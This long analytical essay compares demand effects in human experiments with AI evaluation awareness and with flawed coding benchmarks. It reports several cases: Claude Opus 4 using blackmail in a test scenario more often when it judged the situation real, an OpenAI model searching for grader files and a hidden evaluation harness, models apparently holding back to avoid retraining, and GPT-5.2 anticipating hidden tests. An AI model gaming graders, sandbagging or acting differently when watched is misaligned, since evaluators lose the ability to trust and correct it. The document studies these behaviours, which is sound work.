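Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 online respondents. One tested whether people offered news stories from different outlets preferred those from outlets friendly to their own party. Another asked about using force against a country developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether the country was a democracy. Before each experiment, randomly selected respondents read either a hint about its purpose or an outright statement of what the researchers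 expected. In some versions, different respondents read opposite predictions.

On average, none of this changed the results. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the effect of describing the country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on welfare, the increase was 5 points and only borderline significant. Even the bonus did not change the results among respondents from a commercial survey company.

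Inattention explains part of the null result. About a third of respondents who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list afterwards. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis raised this share by only 10 to 22 percentage points, and many people still got it wrong minutes after reading it. If a statement informs an extra 15% of people and each of them shifts their answers by 20 points, the overall result moves by only 3 points. The null result is therefore good evidence that demand effects seldom distort this kind of survey, but weaker evidence about how people behave once they understand what the researcher wants.

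To address that question, Mummolo and Peterson identified people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment unaided and checked how they responded to the next. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among these people, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if it were real and entirely due to compliance, it would inflate a typical effect from about 18 points to 21. Subtracting 3 points from each of 40 published estimates left most conclusions unchanged. Four estimates changed sign, but none of them had been statistically significant before the subtraction, and two others lost their significance.

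Economists have reached a similar conclusion. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed people in both directions, reasoning that their answer without any pressure should lie somewhere in between. Across 11 classic tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they call modest. The experiments involved around 19,000 participants, according to an earlier version of the paper. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on another 2,254 people, who played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Their beliefs about what the study was testing clearly changed when they were told the hypothesis, but there was no evidence of a demand effect.

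The effects can be much larger when the cue is obvious. In one version of a dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share, de Quidt and colleagues compared each person's choices before and after a message asking them to change the amount. Asking people to share more raised the amount by about half a standard deviation on average. Of the 266 people, 180 moved in the requested direction and seven moved against it. People made the same choice twice, much as in Orne's example of a test repeated after a treatment.

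The broadest estimate comes from *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which pools 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated explicit cues. On average, the cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The effects vary too widely for a researcher to correct for them by subtracting this average. The meta-analysis predicts that the effect in a new study could lie anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations in favour of the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. If the effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, roughly a quarter go against the hypothesis.

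For most online surveys, Orne's worry seems exaggerated. People often don't notice what the researchers want, see only one version of the experiment, never meet the experimenter, and gain nothing by helping them. The evidence is much less reassuring where these conditions do not hold.

### Evaluation awareness in models

People can know that they are in a study without knowing what the study is testing. Psychologists call changes caused by knowing one is in a study Hawthorne effects, though they often use the term loosely. Education researchers have tried to control for these effects by giving a comparison group extra attention, giving it a related activity or telling it that it is in an experiment, but not using the teaching method under test. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) reviewed 86 such studies and found no evidence that these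 groups performed differently from groups that received none of these.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, the counterpart of a person knowing that they are in a study. A model can have it without any idea of the criterion. The agent preparing figures for the board might recognise that the company is fictional and conclude that it is being tested, yet not realise that the grading requires a regional breakdown.

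There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use at least some of the time. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* examined Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an older open model from Meta, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes learned to separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and still worked on real-world examples of both. They also classified current deception tests as test-like. Probes can show that a model contains this information, but not that it uses the information when deciding what to do. METR's report on GPT-5 described more direct evidence, including cases where the model wrote that it was being tested and sometimes identified the particular evaluation.

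Measuring how often this happens raises the same problems as Orne's interviews. One comparison of methods gave five models the opening prompts of 976 conversations, half from published benchmarks and half from real use. When researchers asked directly whether each prompt was a test, four of the five models labelled most prompts as tests, including most of the real ones. When the researchers instead searched the models' written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, they found almost none, even on the benchmark prompts. An open question about what the user really wanted was less leading. But in early trials, models labelled about a quarter of the prompts as tests because being asked to guess the user's motives gave them a cue, as Page's questionnaire had done.

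*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, concludes that frontier models have been observed to detect evaluations and behave differently as a result. Anthropic, for example, put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional situation where it could use blackmail, and had it consider whether the situation was a test. The model used blackmail in about 6% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested, and in more than half of those where it concluded that the situation was real.

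The difference is large, but the model itself determined which group each run fell into. Something else, such as more cautious reasoning from the start, might have made it both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to blackmail. To find out whether awareness caused the difference, researchers need an experiment that changes the awareness and holds everything else constant. Some of the remedies discussed in the survey could serve as such experiments, including suppressing the awareness inside the model and making the test environment more like real use.

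The survey argues that without remedies, evaluation awareness compromises the conclusions drawn from evaluations. This is persuasive for tests of propensity, which aim to see what a model does when it believes the stakes are real, but less so for tests of capability. Psychologists list knowing that one is being evaluated among the conditions for maximum performance, and a model that recognises an exam and tries its hardest provides what a capability test needs. Awareness becomes a problem for such tests if the model holds back, and there is preliminary evidence that some models do so when a high score would lead to retraining or tighter safeguards. It is also a problem if the model misjudges what kind of exam it is taking.

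### The model that looked for the grader

The most detailed case of a model trying to work out how it would be graded is an experimental OpenAI model. OpenAI studied it with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend). The model had been trained to improve its capabilities through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The training included no instruction to think about evaluations.

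An early version of the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of runs, while a later version from the same training run did so in 20.6%.

This reasoning was often specific. In one run the model considered that "the scoring may reward decision to decline due to missing clearance". In others it tried to recall similar test environments by name or speculated about what safety researchers might be trying to catch. In one environment it searched for files with names like "grader" and "evaluate" and tried to open what it called a hidden evaluation harness.

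The figures measure what the model wrote, which is not quite the same as what it recognised. Its written reasoning also became strange in other ways during training. For example, the word "overshadow" went from almost never appearing to appearing about 0.28 times per hundred words. Training evidently changed how the model expressed itself, so part of the tenfold rise may have come from the model mentioning evaluation more often rather than noticing it more often. But a change in vocabulary would not explain why the model searched for the grading script.

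One explanation is scheming. A model with goals of its own would have reason to study its evaluators, because a bad result could lead them to retrain or restrict it. Attempts to find or alter the grading files look strategic, and they are the behaviour that best fits this explanation.

The other explanation doesn't require a hidden goal. Language models learn from text that includes research on AI training, graders and safety tests, so a model starts reinforcement learning with some knowledge of how developers evaluate models. If thinking about the grader occasionally leads to a better score, training will strengthen the habit. The model then resembles a subject who has read the experimenter's earlier papers and keeps trying to produce the right result. When the model searched for the grading script, its written reasoning was about the score and mentioned no further aim. This supports this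 explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

Researchers could test the two explanations by removing the cues. If the habit comes from knowledge about evaluations, it should fade in settings that don't look like tests, or when the model has convincing evidence that nobody is scoring it. Every setting in the study looked like an evaluation, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations. A drop in talk about graders would fit both, because a schemer would also have less reason to think about evaluators if it believed there were none. The model's actions would be more informative. A model that had only learned to satisfy graders should go back to the task as written, while a schemer should pursue its own aim.

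A different experiment would vary the model's knowledge by training one copy on documents describing how its evaluations work, leaving another copy without them, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If this knowledge causes the habit, the informed copy should develop it sooner or more strongly. Researchers could also include tasks where the grader rewards something that plainly makes the work worse. A model that still followed the grader on those tasks would be doing more than responding helpfully to context.

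Under either explanation, a model that gets better at predicting graders can score higher on a benchmark with hidden criteria without any rise in c, as with the new release of model A. The OpenAI result does not show that this happened, because the increase from 2.0% to 20.6% counts wrong guesses as well as right ones. A model that wrongly suspects it is in a safety test may look less capable than it is, because it may decline work that it could do and that the grader wanted done.

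### Where the analogy with human subjects fails

Orne's framework applies well to models where it concerns information. People and models both pick up cues the designer did not intend, and both can mistake one kind of test for another. Asking either of them what they noticed can suggest something they had not noticed. Models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can run quasi-controls on fresh copies of the same model, whereas Orne had to use different people.

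The analogy is much weaker for the size of the effects. Demand effects in online surveys are small partly because many respondents do not take in a sentence that states the hypothesis. A capable language model is far less likely to miss such a sentence, and can spend thousands of words considering what it implies. Human subjects also have little to gain from guessing the hypothesis correctly. Mummolo and Peterson cite research in which experienced online participants, who should be better at guessing hypotheses, produced smaller treatment effects than newcomers. Experience had apparently not taught them to confirm what researchers expect, presumably because they were not paid to do so.

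Reinforcement learning rewards a model for satisfying a grader. If the grader checks something that the instructions omit, a model that guesses the omission correctly raises its score, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the guess. The closest human equivalent is the 25-cent bonus, which did change how workers on Mechanical Turk answered. Those workers received the offer in a single survey, while a model may complete a very large number of graded tasks before anyone evaluates it. The small effects found in human surveys are therefore a poor guide to how much guessing affects a model's score. The size of the effect probably depends on which graders were used in training and how closely the new grader resembles them.

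## What changes when people are told how they will be scored?

Orne thought tests of ability were fairly safe from demand characteristics, because everyone taking one knows what the examiner wants. Psychologists who gave such tests to people in other cultures or to small children found exceptions. Some who failed had the ability but had understood the task differently from the examiner.

### The Kpelle sorting studies

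In the 1960s Michael Cole and his colleagues studied thinking and memory among the Kpelle people of Liberia, many of whom were rice farmers. Joseph Glick, one of the team, showed farmers familiar objects and asked them to put together those that belonged together. Many psychologists took sorting by category, with foods in one pile and tools in another, as a sign of abstract thought. Most of the farmers grouped the objects by use or appearance instead.

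Scribner (1976), in *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research*, reports that when Glick asked the Kpelle farmers why they had sorted the objects as they did, many said that a clever person would do it that way and that it made "Kpelle sense". Glick then asked one person to sort the objects again as a stupid person might, and that person produced perfect categories. Glick's criterion was sorting by category, but the farmers apparently thought he was testing their cleverness and applied their own standard of it. In the earlier formula, the person who sorted the objects again had a high c and a low q.

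In Scribner's account, only one person re-sorts everything correctly when the researchers ask how a fool would do it, and Scribner calls the material anecdotal. In the version that Malcolm Gladwell wrote for *The New Yorker*, which Shields (2008) quotes in *How Would a Fool Do It?*, the tribesmen do this as a group. One case shows that someone can have the ability and still fail the test, but not how many of the other farmers could have done the same.

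Other evidence makes it likely that the farmers had the categories. John Kellemu, a researcher raised in a Kpelle town, questioned elders for *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) and charted how their language divides "things" into classes such as food. The team worried that Kellemu's sixteen years of Western education had shaped the chart, or that the elders had just agreed with his suggestions. So they asked other adults to make up sentences using the class names and to say which names could sensibly replace which. The same classes generally emerged.

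Not all Kpelle sort by use. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes a larger study in which Scribner asked people to sort 25 objects from five categories. She chose objects that people could link just as easily by an activity, such as sewing, which links a needle, scissors and a shirt. Participants kept sorting until they produced the same groups twice in a row. High-school students almost always sorted by category. Two groups of adults who had never been to school, one with paid jobs and one farming rice in a village on a road, also mostly sorted by category. Category sorting fell sharply only in a bush village five hours from the nearest road, and even there the categories had some influence.

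The groups differed much more in how they explained their sorting. In the bush village, 70% of people gave reasons unrelated to the objects, such as "my sense told me to do it this way". Cole and Scribner count these answers as arbitrary. Glick had treated a similar remark as a clue to what people thought he was testing, and the same may be true of some of the villagers' answers.

Cole and Scribner also describe a less dramatic comparison with more people, Scottish and Zambian schoolchildren. When sorting pictures of toy vehicles and animals, the Scottish children divided the two main groups into smaller ones without prompting, while many of the Zambian children did so only when explicitly asked. When sorting the actual toys, both groups made the subdivisions unprompted. A researcher who used only pictures and accepted only the first sort would have underrated the Zambian children.

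### When explaining the task is not enough

The earlier formula sets q to 1 when the criterion is stated, but Scribner found that people can still misunderstand a task after a careful explanation. She told Kpelle villagers, for example, that all stores in Kpelleland are in a town and that Mr. Ukatu has a store in Kpelleland, then asked whether his store is in a town. Unschooled villagers had earlier answered such syllogisms no better than chance. Scribner suspected that they treated the problems as questions of fact, so she worked with expert translators on instructions explaining that the problems were hypothetical. She also used practice problems to show that the answer follows from the statements alone.

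To check what people had understood, she asked them to make up a problem of the same kind. A tailor offered one about a man whose son is up a palm tree cutting nuts. The man hears a sound and has to find out whether a nut fell or his son did. The tailor had understood that the game was about reasoning, but his problem, unlike a syllogism, has several good answers. It resembled a traditional Kpelle riddle, which is won by whoever argues most persuasively. If villagers treated the syllogisms as riddles, they may have cared more about giving a clever reason than about the yes-or-no answer the researchers were scoring.

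A low score can also persist when the goal is clear. Cole and colleagues read people a list of twenty words (foods, clothes, tools and utensils) and asked them to recall as many as they could. Scores were low and hardly improved with practice. The researchers wondered whether people were not trying. They offered some adults up to 25 cents for good recall on top of a 35-cent fee, at a time when 75 cents was a good day's wage, but the money made no difference to their scores.

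They then tried hints with schoolchildren aged 10 to 14, in groups of ten. Some heard the names of the four categories before the list, some before recalling it, some at both points and some at neither. All four groups recalled about 11.5 words. A fifth group had to recall the words one category at a time, for example all the tools and then all the foods. These children recalled 16.6 words at the first attempt and 17.6 at the fourth. On the fifth attempt, when they could recall the words in any order, they recalled 15.4, compared with an average of 12.9 in the other groups.

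The children had therefore remembered more words than they could produce unaided. They knew the goal all along but lacked a method, and the category names alone did not give them one. American schoolchildren responded in much the same way. The names made no difference to how many words they recalled, but recalling by category helped from the start. Likewise, if an agent does no better when the missing criterion is added to its instructions, it may still have the ability.

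The memory studies also give a reason to be cautious about promising remedies. In one pilot, the experimenter held the objects over four chairs, one for each category, and recall improved a great deal. When a new experimenter ran a larger version in a different area, people recalled 17 or 18 items in every condition, even with a single chair. Further work showed that the effect depended heavily on how the experimenter behaved around the chairs. Scribner's essay, written five years after the report, still lists the chairs among the changes that dramatically improved recall.

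### Conservation and the naughty teddy

The psychologist Jean Piaget used conservation tasks to test whether children understand that rearranging things does not change how many there are. An adult lays out two equal rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads one row out and asks again. Young children often answer that the longer row has more.

In *Conservation Accidents*, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson (1974) suspected that children were misreading the adult, since it is natural to think a change matters when a grown-up makes it deliberately and then repeats a question. They tested 80 children aged about four to six, and in one version a "naughty teddy" escaped from a box and disarranged the counters. Donaldson later reported in *Children's Minds* that 50 of the 80 children said the number was still the same when the teddy moved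 the counters, compared with 13 when the adult did.

The 37 children could have answered correctly without understanding number, because "the same" was always the right answer and a child could give it while ignoring what the teddy had done. In *The Effect of Experimenter's Intention on the Child's Understanding of Conservation*, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye (1986) tested this by including trials in which the number changed. The accident helped children when the counters had only moved, but made them less accurate when something had been added or taken away. At least some of the passes in the original study were therefore probably false.

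In the formula, McGarrigle and Donaldson meant to raise q, the chance that a child understood the question. They also seem to have raised b, the chance of a right answer for some other reason. Either change would raise the score. Moore and Frye could distinguish the two changes because they included trials where the easy answer was wrong. Anyone who rewrites an agent's instructions and sees its score rise needs the same kind of check.

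### The ability to identify criteria

Unlike the researchers in the Kpelle and conservation studies, employers often hide their criteria deliberately. In an assessment centre, trained assessors rate job candidates on dimensions such as cooperation or persuasiveness during exercises such as a group discussion, a presentation and a role play with a difficult customer. Candidates often don't know the dimensions. In structured interviews, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide, which employers also commonly keep secret.

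Martin Kleinmann, Cornelius König, Pia Ingold and their colleagues have studied candidates' "ability to identify criteria", meaning how well they work out what the assessors are looking for. Researchers usually measure this by asking candidates, after each exercise or question, to write down what they think the assessors were rating, with examples of the behaviour they had in mind. Trained raters then score how well these guesses match the real dimensions, typically from 0 (no match) to 3 (full match), and average the scores. The average is close to a direct measurement of q.

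People who are better at guessing the criteria tend to get better ratings, though the correlations in these studies have mostly been modest to moderate, roughly 0.2 to 0.5. König, Melchers and colleagues (2007), in *Candidates' Ability to Identify Criteria in Nontransparent Selection Procedures*, put 95 people through both an assessment centre and a structured interview. Those who guessed well in one tended to guess well in the other, and how well they guessed in one predicted their ratings in the other, even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive ability. This suggests that good guesses are not only luck or familiarity with one exercise.

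So far this looks like construct-irrelevant variance, since a candidate can be persuasive without knowing that anyone is rating persuasiveness. But the case for keeping the criteria hidden rests on the finding that people who identify them also tend to do better at work. *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2015) examined situational interviews, which ask candidates what they would do in an imagined work situation. Interviewees who were better at identifying the criteria received better performance ratings from their supervisors, and the interview predicted job performance less well once the researchers held this ability constant. *Situation Assessment as an Ignored Factor in the Behavioral Consistency Paradigm* (Jansen, Melchers and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar conclusion about selection procedures more broadly.

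Kleinmann and his colleagues explain this by noting that in most jobs, managers, customers and co-workers rarely spell out everything they expect, so employees have to work it out themselves. Candidates have to do the same when a selection procedure has hidden criteria. If an employer tells every candidate the criteria, those who are good at working out what is expected lose their advantage, and the employer loses information about a skill the job requires.

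A small calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose that success at work is the product of q, the ability to work out what is wanted, and c, the ability to do it, and that nothing else matters. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and we assume that q and c are uncorrelated and vary equally on that scale. A test with disclosed criteria measures only c, so its correlation with success at work is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A test with hidden criteria measures c and the skill of guessing what assessors want, which may differ from the skill of guessing what a manager wants. Its correlation with success at work is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two guessing skills.

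The hidden test predicts better only if r is above about 0.41. Its correlation is a perfect 1 if the two kinds of guessing are the same skill, but falls to 0.5 if they are unrelated, in which case hiding the criteria makes the test worse. The numbers are artificial, but they show that a hidden criterion needs to be hidden in roughly the way real expectations are. A manager's unspoken wish for a regional breakdown probably is, but a file path that nobody mentioned probably isn't.

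### What disclosure does to validity

Employers can measure candidates more accurately by disclosing their criteria. In assessment centres, ratings of one dimension, such as cooperation, have long tended to agree poorly across exercises, while ratings of different dimensions within one exercise agree too well, a sign that the ratings don't measure the dimensions they are named after. *Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) found that telling interviewees the dimensions raised their ratings and made the ratings a better measure of those dimensions. This may be because candidates who know they are being rated on cooperation show as much of it as they can, while those who don't know may never show any.

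*Transparency of Assessment Centers* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2016) compared assessment centres that told candidates the dimensions being scored with centres that did not. Ratings from the undisclosed version predicted job performance better. Disclosure can therefore improve a score as a measure of a named ability while making it a worse predictor of job performance.

The difference between maximum and typical performance helps to explain this. In *The Impact of Making Targeted Dimensions Transparent on Relations with Typical Performance Predictors*, Kimberly Smith-Jentsch (2007) compared exercises in which people were told the dimensions they would be rated on with exercises in which they were not. Measures of what people usually do, such as personality scales, were more closely related to the ratings when people did not know the dimensions. Someone who is rarely assertive can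 be assertive for half an hour if they know it will be rated, and their rating is then a poor guide to how they usually behave.

This is the best evidence that a score on a hidden criterion can be useful, but it has weaknesses. Many of the studies used simulated selection procedures with around a hundred participants, and much of the work comes from one network of researchers. Candidates also write down their guesses after the exercise, so they may infer its purpose from what they have just done, as Orne noted of his own subjects. A person who happened to cooperate may conclude that cooperation was being assessed. The correlation across different procedures makes this less worrying, because candidates cannot base their guesses in an assessment centre on how they behaved in an interview, but the same habits might show up in both.

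The evidence justifies using a hidden criterion to predict how someone will perform in a job with unspoken expectations, but none of it suggests that the resulting score is a good estimate of c. An employer who rejects a candidate for missing the point of an exercise may be making a sound decision, but would be wrong to conclude that the candidate could not have done what the assessors wanted.

### "Be creative"

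Researchers have also tested how changing a single sentence in the instructions affects scores. In a divergent-thinking test, a common measure of creative potential, people might have a few minutes to think of uses for a brick. They are traditionally told to list as many as possible. If researchers then score the ideas for originality, they are using a criterion they didn't state, after directing people towards quantity.

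Telling people to be creative makes their ideas more creative on average, though they usually produce fewer of them. Nusbaum, Silvia and Beaty (2014), in *Ready, Set, Create*, found both effects when 141 young adults did one task with this instruction and one without it. Creativity increased more for people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Effects of Explicit Instructions to "Be Creative" on the Psychological Meaning of Divergent Thinking Test Scores*, David Harrington (1975) found that the number of creative uses people gave for objects was more closely related to personality measures of creativity when they knew that creativity counted.

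The instruction therefore raises the originality score and also changes what that score correlates with. Without it, someone who lists forty dull uses for a brick may have done exactly what the researchers asked, and the researchers don't learn whether that person could have thought of four good ones. But people list fewer ideas when they know that quality matters, so whether disclosure has helped or harmed performance depends on whether the researchers report originality or the number of ideas.

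### "What would you do?" and "what should you do?"

A situational judgement test describes a problem at work, such as a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, and offers several responses. Some versions ask people what they would do, and others ask what they should do or which response is most effective. Both versions can use the same situations and scoring key.

McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues (2007) compared the two in a meta-analysis, *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*. Scores on "should" versions correlated 0.35 with cognitive ability, against 0.19 for "would" versions. "Would" scores correlated more strongly with agreeableness (0.37 against 0.19), conscientiousness (0.34 against 0.24) and emotional stability (0.35 against 0.12). Asking what people should do, rather than what they would do, makes the test more a measure of knowledge and reasoning and less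 a measure of personality. But both versions predicted job performance about equally well, with a correlation of 0.26.

The meta-analysis compared correlations, so it does not show whether one instruction produces higher scores. In *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity in a High-Stakes Context* (2009), Filip Lievens, Paul Sackett and Tine Buyse tested this by giving 2,184 medical college applicants the same test with randomly varied instructions. Average scores hardly differed and both versions predicted later performance equally well, although the "should" version again correlated more with cognitive ability.

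The similar averages suggest that many applicants who were asked "what would you do?" answered with what they thought they should do. That is sensible, since they want a place at medical school and know they are being judged however the question is worded, but it limits what an evaluator can learn by asking about typical behaviour.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners who subtract marks for wrong answers generally say so, because otherwise people would be penalized for guessing when they had every reason to guess. Under the usual formula, a right answer to a question with k options earns one point, a blank earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a point. With five options, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so on average it gains nothing.

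David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, pointed out that under this formula answering a question never lowers a test taker's expected score compared with leaving it blank, and raises it if they have any partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of the five options has a one-in-three chance of being right, and gains on average 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4, or a sixth of a point, by answering. Leaving twelve such questions blank therefore lowers the expected score by two points. Yet examiners who use the formula often advise people not to guess, and those who follow this advice too cautiously lose marks.

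Even when people know the scoring rule, they respond to it differently because they vary in how much they dislike losing points and how well they judge their own knowledge. A score meant to measure knowledge of history or chemistry therefore also measures willingness to guess. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommended counting only right answers, which gives everyone the same reason to answer every question.

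Their paper is a theoretical analysis and does not estimate how much penalties matter in practice. Chile provided a natural experiment when it removed penalties for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski (2020), in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, found that the change reduced the gender gap in the number of skipped questions by 70% and narrowed the gap in scores in several subjects. The penalty had lowered some people's scores more than others' and made the scores depend partly on willingness to guess. Developers who penalise AI models for wrong answers face a similar problem.

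### People and language models given misleading instructions

All these instructions were at least compatible with the scoring. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) also tested instructions that conflicted with it. The underlying task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One group of people saw a suitable question between the two sentences, a second saw an irrelevant remark, such as one about overcooking bonito flakes, and a third saw no text there. A fourth group saw a different question, such as whether the two sentences shared many words, whose right answer was the wrong answer to the underlying task.

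The researchers collected 597 responses through Mechanical Turk and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. Each participant saw only one test question before the control questions, so nobody could learn the task by practising. People mostly ignored the irrelevant remarks and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. When the remark was a complaint about Middle English grammar, for example, people scored 79% and the four language models scored between 67% and 83%. People and models seem to have shared a default idea of what to do when given two sentences and a question mark. As Webson and colleagues acknowledge, this default may be unusually natural, so other hidden tasks could be much harder to guess.

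People and most of the models responded differently to misleading questions. People answered the question they had read, so they scored badly on the underlying task, which was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. They scored zero when one question asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, although people given a suitable question did well. The older models T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, often judged whether one sentence followed from the other regardless of the instructions. GPT-4 was generally closer to people, although its results varied widely between instructions.

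These models are several generations old, so the study is no guide to how well current ones follow instructions. It is still a clear example of a grader that rewards the wrong thing. The models that ignored their instructions looked more capable on the hidden task than the people who followed them. METR's faulty thresholds similarly favoured models that overshot the stated target.

### What the testing profession requires

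The main professional rules for testing in the United States are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education last revised in 2014. They favour disclosure but allow exceptions. Test takers should receive information in advance about the test, its intended use and the scoring criteria, as far as this is "consistent with obtaining valid responses". A separate standard requires instructions to be detailed enough for people to respond as the test developer intended, and to include the scoring criteria where appropriate.

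The exception covers tests that disclosure would spoil. A personality questionnaire would be useless if it came with its scoring key, and an employer who wants to see whether candidates notice an unspoken expectation can't announce it. The exception doesn't apply when a developer forgot to mention a requirement.

Developers also can't tell whether their instructions are detailed enough just by rereading them, as Scribner's experience with the syllogisms shows.

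## How often do AI benchmarks grade on requirements the task leaves out?

Many coding benchmarks reuse instructions that were written for other purposes. SWE-bench, built in 2023, uses issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass the tests that came with the developer's fix. Users wrote the issues for people who knew the project and could ask questions, and developers wrote the tests to check one particular solution, so the tests sometimes check things the issue never mentions.

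In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench problems that were graded on requirements the task left out. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then quoted scores on it in most major model releases.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had flaws that made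 them extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require an implementation detail that the issue does not specify. One such problem comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that its diagram generator ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If an agent fixes the diagrams but gives its function another name, the test file crashes on loading and the agent fails before any test checks the diagrams.

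In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one issue reports that a function in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, misses the solution x = 0 to xⁿ = a mod p when a is divisible by p. The developer's fix also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug described in the issue but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited problems had miscellaneous flaws.

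None of these percentages applies to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because a strong model, o3, kept failing them, so impossible problems are bound to be overrepresented. If none of the other 362 had a flaw, 16.4% of the benchmark's problems would be flawed, and 15% would have an unstated detail or function. The 15% figure probably understates how many problems have hidden criteria. If o3 reliably guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, it would have solved the problem, and OpenAI would not have audited it. Those omissions would not have lowered o3's score, but they could lower another model's.

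### When a model remembers the requirement

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which adds 6.2 points to its score on a 500-problem benchmark. In one problem from Django, a web framework, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only`, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and noted that the code it was given might be older than those versions. It decided to add the parameter and wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

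Contamination usually means that a model was trained on the benchmark's problems or solutions. In this case, training on Django's release notes was apparently enough, and any developer would want a coding model to be trained on those. Removing the benchmark from the training data would therefore not have prevented the problem.

Contamination helps a model more when the grading criterion is hidden. Remembering the original fix for a fully specified task saves a model work it might have managed anyway, but on the Pylint task it gives the model a function name it could not have worked out through programming skill. In the earlier formula, remembering the fix raises q, the chance of knowing the criterion. OpenAI reports evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed for this reason. Differences between models' scores on such tasks therefore partly reflect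 what was in their training data.

To gauge the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini produced the exact change to a rule for validating usernames. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. The results show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many problems were contaminated, so the effect on the models' scores is unknown.

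### SWE-Bench Pro and the 80% pass rate

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Each task supplements the original issue with a list of requirements written by people. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months after making it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a 731-task coding benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and some instructions were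 misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions call for a single space and the hidden test expects two.

Yet the leading score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 tasks, more than either count of sound tasks.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
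|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks a model can have passed at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes still to explain | 26 | 36 |

The minimum assumes that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of them, it must have passed 109 of the 200 tasks that the reviewing agents classified as broken.

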